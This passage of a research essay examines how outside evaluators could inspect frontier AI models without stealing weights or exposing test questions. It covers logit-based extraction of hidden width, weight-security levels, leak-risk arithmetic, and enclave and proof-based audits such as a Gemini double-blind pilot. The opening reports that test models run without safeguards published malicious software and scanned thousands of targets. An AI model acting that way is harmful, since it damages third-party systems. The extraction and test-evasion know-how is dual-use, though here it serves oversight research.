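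The matrix also focuses on what people do with access and mostly leaves out what a model does by itself. Yet the clearest harm from testing so far has come from models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that resulted from tests in which it had deliberately run its models without their cyber safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, and another scanned about 9,000 targets. A query-only rule would not have prevented these incidents if it let testers turn the safeguards off.

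### What output scores reveal

For one kind of leak, researchers have worked out exactly what an outsider can learn. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of h activations by a table of weights to produce a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g

Here g is the list of activations, W is the table of weights, and z is the list of scores. The model's hidden width, h, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. Companies may keep h secret because it gives a clue to the model's size.

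Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, and its scores are g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂. If we plot each prompt's three scores as a point in three dimensions, all the points lie on one plane, because the third score is always the sum of the other two. Anyone who collects enough points can see that they vary in only two independent directions and infer that the width is two.

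For a real model, let Q be a table of the scores from n different prompts. Then

rank(Q) ≤ h

where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the scores vary. The rank normally grows with each new prompt until n reaches h, and then stops. The point where it stops reveals the width.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this worked on commercial models. OpenAI's interface didn't display all the scores, but the researchers could work out the rest using features it then offered. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the widths of two older models, ada and babbage (1,024 and 2,048), and the whole last layer of each, for less than $20 in total. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the widths, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the last layers would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.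 OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Even a complete last layer is a small part of a large model. The researchers also tested the method on the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width, h, of 8,192. Its last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They recovered each layer only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, and proved that the method cannot recover the layer exactly. They saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one.

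OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, so those prices no longer apply. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since shown that the scores can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer beneath, which is information about the model's structure rather than a copy of its weights.

An evaluator with grey-box access might receive all of a model's logits directly and could then calculate its width. A law that gave evaluators full logits would therefore let them learn the width, unless the developer limited the logits or added noise. This would expose a trade secret, but it wouldn't give the evaluator a working model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether logit-based attacks are a greater threat than training a rival model on the original model's answers, which requires no logits.

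### Using the weights without holding them

In February 2023 Meta gave copies of LLaMA's weights to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considers this the only certain case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It says a later leak from the French company Mistral was arguably another.

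The risk from handing out copies grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the file (an invented figure), ten recipients give a 1% chance of at least one leak and 1,000 give a 63% chance. One leak is enough to lose control of the file, because anyone can then copy it again.

An evaluator with de facto white-box access works on the developer's servers and has no copy of the model's weights to leak. The LLaMA leak is therefore strong evidence that distributing copies is risky, but weak evidence that white-box inspection is.

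Inspection on the developer's servers still carries some risk. An evaluator who could download a layer's inputs and outputs for enough prompts might in principle solve for its weights. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2019 showing that someone who can compute the gradients of a small two-layer network can rebuild it almost exactly. Such methods don't work on commercial language models, partly because these are far larger and more complicated, and partly because outsiders see their outputs only at limited precision. An evaluator with full access to the internals might see outputs at higher precision, which would remove one of the obstacles. Developers therefore have a good reason to let evaluators take away results but not unlimited raw activations.

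### How secure developers are now

RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. After interviewing more than 30 experts, it proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic staff training |
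| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

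A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, based on an overall judgement rather than an audit. At that level, a determined state could probably still steal their weights. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what SL5 would require of AI data centres.

Company information may be easier to reach than weights. In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between staff. Anthropic said that they didn't reach its source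 code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity, and that it closed the access the same day. Nothing suggests that the messages contained training methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to find such methods in messages, among other places.

The security levels complicate any rule that deepens access as risk rises. A more dangerous model needs stronger protection, and the higher levels work largely by keeping people and machines away from the weights. At SL5, even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. Evaluators would therefore face the tightest restrictions on the models that most need deep inspection. They might have to work on site or through a narrow interface, which would take longer.

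Evaluators would also have to improve their own security. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. If an evaluator with 20 staff can log in to a model that the developer protects at SL4, a foreign intelligence service may find the evaluator much easier to attack than the developer. Evaluators add relatively little risk while a state can already break into the developer, but they would add more as developers became harder to attack directly.

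### What evaluators add to the existing risk

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant threat, but they disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some thought companies could not protect the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A rough calculation shows how evaluators compare with staff. Suppose 50 employees have access to the weights all year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a leak in that time. The chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%. Six evaluators who have the same access for two months add one person-year, which raises the chance to about 5.0%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

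If the company had only ten employees with access, the starting risk would be about 1%, but the evaluators would still add about 0.1 percentage points. A developer's poor security therefore makes the added risk look small by comparison but barely reduces it. The decision to allow deeper access should depend on the added risk. If the evaluators were ten times as likely as employees to cause a leak, they would add nearly one percentage point. In the earlier invented example, deeper access at that level of risk was worthwhile only for the more dangerous model.

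The rate for evaluators could be higher or lower. Evaluators usually have narrower permissions than engineers, and they leave when the work ends. But they may work from less secure offices and for several developers. They also learn things that few employees need to know. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its safety classifiers will learn how to get past its protections, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a cyberattack. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but give no figure.

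In the nearest recent case, in April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no sign that its core systems were affected. The group didn't get the model's weights, but it could still use the model when the story came out. Someone could misuse an evaluator's account in the same way, even if the account allowed only queries.

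A brief search of public reports found no theft or leak through a safety evaluator. The closest case is the LLaMA leak, which happened after Meta sent copies of the model to approved researchers. That is different from letting a hired evaluator examine a closed model on the company's servers.

The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring. Companies might not disclose a leak, and evaluators have rarely had access deep enough to leak much. Even if we knew that 30 assessments had passed without a leak, the true rate could still be nearly 10% per assessment. If those assessments had involved only queries, we would learn almost nothing from them about the risk from fine-tuning or reading activations.

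### Data that would allow an estimate

Developers and evaluators could start by recording, for every assessment, who had access, what they could do, how long the access lasted and when each account closed. They would also need to count security failures and near misses, and collect the same information about employees and contractors. Hurel and colleagues want companies to share information about access-related incidents, perhaps privately at first, and use it to correct the matrix.

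Counting leaks alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one assessment in 1,000 causes a leak, evaluators would need about 3,000 assessments without one. It would be quicker to estimate each step that could lead to a leak. For accounts that stay open after the work ends, for example,

chance of a leak = chance an account stays open × chance someone exploits an open account

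If five assessments in 100 leave an account open, and intruders exploit one open account in 50, this route adds a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% risk of intrusion per assessment. Developers can count the open accounts from their own records. They could estimate how often intruders exploit them from security tests and from other industries' experience with contractors' accounts. Adding estimates for the other routes, such as bribery or stolen laptops, would give a rough total.

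Developers could also hire people to pose as dishonest evaluators and try to steal decoy files. They could repeat the test with query access, fine-tuning access, and full access to activations on the company's servers. If the testers stole no more with deep access than with queries, developers would have to justify keeping deep access rare mainly by its cost and the need to protect trade secrets. If testers with deep access regularly stole large parts of a decoy model, developers would have good reason to refuse that access until they had fixed the weakness.

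## Whether access can be deep without exposing the model

Evaluators can already test a model without holding its weights. In August 2026, a pilot at Google also kept the test questions hidden from the developer, but it covered only a black-box test. Nobody has yet shown that an evaluator can explore a closed frontier model's activations, or fine-tune the model, without either side revealing confidential information to the other.

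### Two sets of secrets

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Test questions can end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, and questions about pathogens or hacking can themselves be dangerous. Knowing how a test works can also be enough to cheat on it. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and made the cars run differently during it. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model.

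Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let Pₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and Rₘ what it needs from the evaluator, and let Pₑ and Rₑ be the same for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need activations, for example. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to find out is to read logs that contain the test questions.

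Testing a model through an ordinary API keeps its weights private but lets the developer see the evaluator's questions. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but an evaluator may have no way to check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Hiding the test from the developer also has a drawback, because the developer often knows best how to draw out what its model can do. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and better information. That is plausible, but only if the developer provides that access and information.

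### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | What the developer can hide | What the evaluator can hide | What they must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box interface | Run the operations on offer, such as reading a layer or fine-tuning a copy | Weights, and anything the interface omits | Little, unless the developer keeps no logs | The developer's word about which model is running and what it records | Building the interface |
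| Work on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer permits, with staff at hand | Whatever it keeps off the evaluator's machines | Very little | People, contracts and supervision | Staff time on both sides |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirm that a stated computation took place | Weights, with some kinds of proof | Nothing, in the designs so far | The mathematics, and the software that implements it | Computing power |
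| Secure enclave | Run code that both sides have approved | Weights and parts of its code | Test questions, the model's answers and parts of its code | The chipmaker, the host and the software inside | Legal agreements and code review |

#### Interfaces and visits

With a white-box interface, the developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves its servers, though this would do little to protect training methods. If a layer has 8,192 activations for each token, stored in two bytes each, the raw activations for a million tokens would fill about 16 gigabytes. A probe's scores for 10,000 transcripts, at four bytes each, would fill only 40 kilobytes. If the developer let out one gigabyte per assessment, a thief would need 2,000 assessments to copy a two-terabyte file of weights.

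An interface can also let evaluators query training data. EleutherAI, a research group, describes an arrangement in which an evaluator writes a query, tests it on invented data with the same structure as the real data, and then has it run on the real data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal of this kind required the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code, which would reveal the evaluator's methods.

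Evaluators who work at the developer's offices have more freedom, because they can change their plans from hour to hour and ask an engineer why a result looks odd. Brundage and colleagues define two safeguards for such visits. Clean rooms are isolated settings for analysing sensitive information. Clean teams are people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research suggests reading large numbers of raw chains of thought on machines that the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave.

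None of this protects the evaluator's secrets. A developer that owns the machines can record the test questions and copy the evaluator's private probes.

#### Proofs about a computation

To use a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then computes a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights. This would let an overseer catch a developer that swapped in a different model after a test. But it wouldn't explain the model's behaviour, and in the designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer still sees the whole audit.

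The main obstacle has been cost, which is falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. A year later, *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 0.02 seconds per token. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, does, and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter that the model actually uses on a token. At that rate, proving a million-token transcript from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take

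0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 56,000 seconds

or about 16 hours on similar hardware. The real figure would probably be higher, because FlashProve's result comes from texts of only 1,024 tokens and some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

Faster proofs can reveal parts of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove one. But the method's proofs include some of the model's weights and activations. Researchers are also extending proofs to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

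#### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Users also need to know what software is running inside, which they check through a process called attestation.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints. A user sends the enclave a fresh random number, receives a signed report that includes it, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the host from passing off an old report as a new one. If the fingerprints match the software the user expects, the user sends the private data.

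Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. If the approved software copies the test questions to the developer, the attestation report will still be valid. Someone therefore has to read the source code and be able to rebuild the program from it to confirm that the result has the same fingerprint as the running program.

### The Gemini pilot

In the pilot, two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. AVERI used safety questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which ran on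 PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks what software it is running.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to write code against.
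4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Everything travels over encrypted connections, and either side may black out parts of its code.
5. Each party reads the other's visible code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

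Because each party is approving blacked-out code it can't read, a tool also checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A function that multiplies two tables of numbers, for example, is public knowledge and doesn't connect to the internet. The developer can hide how it combines such functions, and the evaluator can still be fairly sure that the hidden code won't transmit the questions.

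MINT Research reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public therefore learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post rather than from timing the pilot. They found that the main burden was the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code.

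A smaller trial in 2024 had suggested the same. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, and neither side had a real secret at stake. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the important difference in 2026 was that both sides supplied material they wanted to protect.

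### What the pilot left exposed

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report shows that this depended partly on trusting Google.

Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor checked against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it had to trust that the unseen code would not leak the questions, and the procedure is meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

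Google also owned the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not build an identical copy, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys.

Physical access is another weakness, because an enclave's guarantees hold only if the host can't get the chip's secrets without the manufacturer's help. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted such secrets from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With the stolen keys, an attacker could run AI software outside any enclave while appearing to run it inside one. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company has in its own data centres. Nothing suggests that Google did this. The security firm CENSUS tested the same type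 of Google machine and found that its basic protections worked, though it also found weaknesses that need fixing.

The evaluators bore most of the remaining risk, because Gemini's weights stayed on Google's hardware while the questions were sent to a machine owned by Google, the company under test. If a neutral company had hosted the enclave, the questions would have been safer from Google, but Google would have had to worry about the host. The technical report's 30 authors all belong to organisations that took part, and half work at Google, so an independent attempt to break the arrangement's security would be valuable.

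The remaining limit is model size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verification technology, says that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale. At two bytes per parameter, an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such GPUs just to hold its weights. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

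### Why exploration is harder to approve

AVERI sent questions to Gemini and received answers. It could have learned as much through an ordinary API, so the enclave protected the test but did not give AVERI deeper access to the model.

The closest thing to white-box work in an enclave is a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with public weights and about 744 billion parameters. The test used eight GPUs and a tool from the UK's institute that copies out activations as the model runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that confidential computing made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the enclaves. A GPU normally replays a recorded series of instructions for each token. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so the processor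 has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions one by one, and encryption delays each of them.

One set of their timings shows how the delays add up.

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds |
| With the tool reading activations | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds |

Reading the activations more than tripled the time even without an enclave. The enclave added only a small part of the delay, so the extra time it takes is by itself a weak reason to refuse. But because the weights were public, the test couldn't show whether a developer with secrets to protect would accept the arrangement.

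Such a developer would find a fixed test much easier to approve. The evaluator can write all the code for 10,000 questions in advance, and both sides review it once. In exploratory work, each result determines the next experiment. An evaluator might notice an odd activation, build a probe for it, find that the probe also reacts to role-play, and then try steering. If each experiment needed 27 minutes of joint review, as the 2024 trial did, 40 experiments would need 18 hours. The evaluator would probably drop the speculative experiments, which may be the ones that find something unexpected.

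The results also pose a greater risk to the developer. In the pilot, the approved output was a set of answers, like those any customer receives. When an evaluator studies activations, the output is information about the model's internals. A hidden program that used only harmless arithmetic could still copy part of the weights into the results file. The list of permitted functions would not prevent this, because it only stops data from leaving by unapproved routes, and the results file is an approved one. The developer would have to limit the size and type of the results and keep track of what they reveal together.

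Enclaves also make failed experiments harder to diagnose. According to Anthropic, enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces so that nobody can monitor or alter a program as it runs. Researchers depend on these features when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. Engineers can build measurements into the approved software, as Pour Demain did, but they have to choose them beforehand.

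Fine-tuning raises further problems. The developer would want proof that the altered copy was deleted afterwards. An enclave can provide this by deleting its contents when it shuts down. The developer would also want to prevent the evaluator from training the model to output its own secrets. And training generally takes far more memory than running a model, which makes the size limit more restrictive.

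Approving operations instead of whole programs is one way to avoid repeated approval. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard set of instruments that return measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit for results. An evaluator could then combine the instruments freely, up to a limit on the total data released. According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but engineers still have to build and test the instruments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise finds a gap between possible and existing secure auditing systems.

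### The demonstration still needed

A convincing demonstration would use a closed model of frontier size, spread across many GPUs, in an enclave that the developer neither hosts nor verifies. Researchers would plant hidden faults in some copies of the model but not others. One team of evaluators would work at the developer's offices with full access to the internals. A second, equally skilled team would have the same number of days but work only through the enclave. Both teams would need to read activations, train their own probes, and fine-tune and steer the model, which Apollo Research considers necessary for countering evaluation awareness.

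Two groups of attackers would try to break the arrangement at the same time. The first would act as dishonest evaluators and try to extract the model's weights through the approved results. The second would have the combined resources of a dishonest developer and host, including physical access to the machines, and would try to recover the evaluators' questions and probes.

If the enclave team found nearly as many faults as the office team, with no more false alarms, and neither group of attackers obtained anything useful, developers could no longer cite theft as a strong reason to refuse deep access. If the enclave team found far fewer faults, overseers would still have to visit the developer for the most serious questions and accept that the developer could watch them work. If any attacks succeeded, engineers would learn what to fix before anyone relied on the system for a dangerous model.

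The organisers could begin with a large public model such as GLM-5.1, since a leak would do no harm. They could then find out whether evaluators do good work through an enclave before asking any developer to risk its weights.
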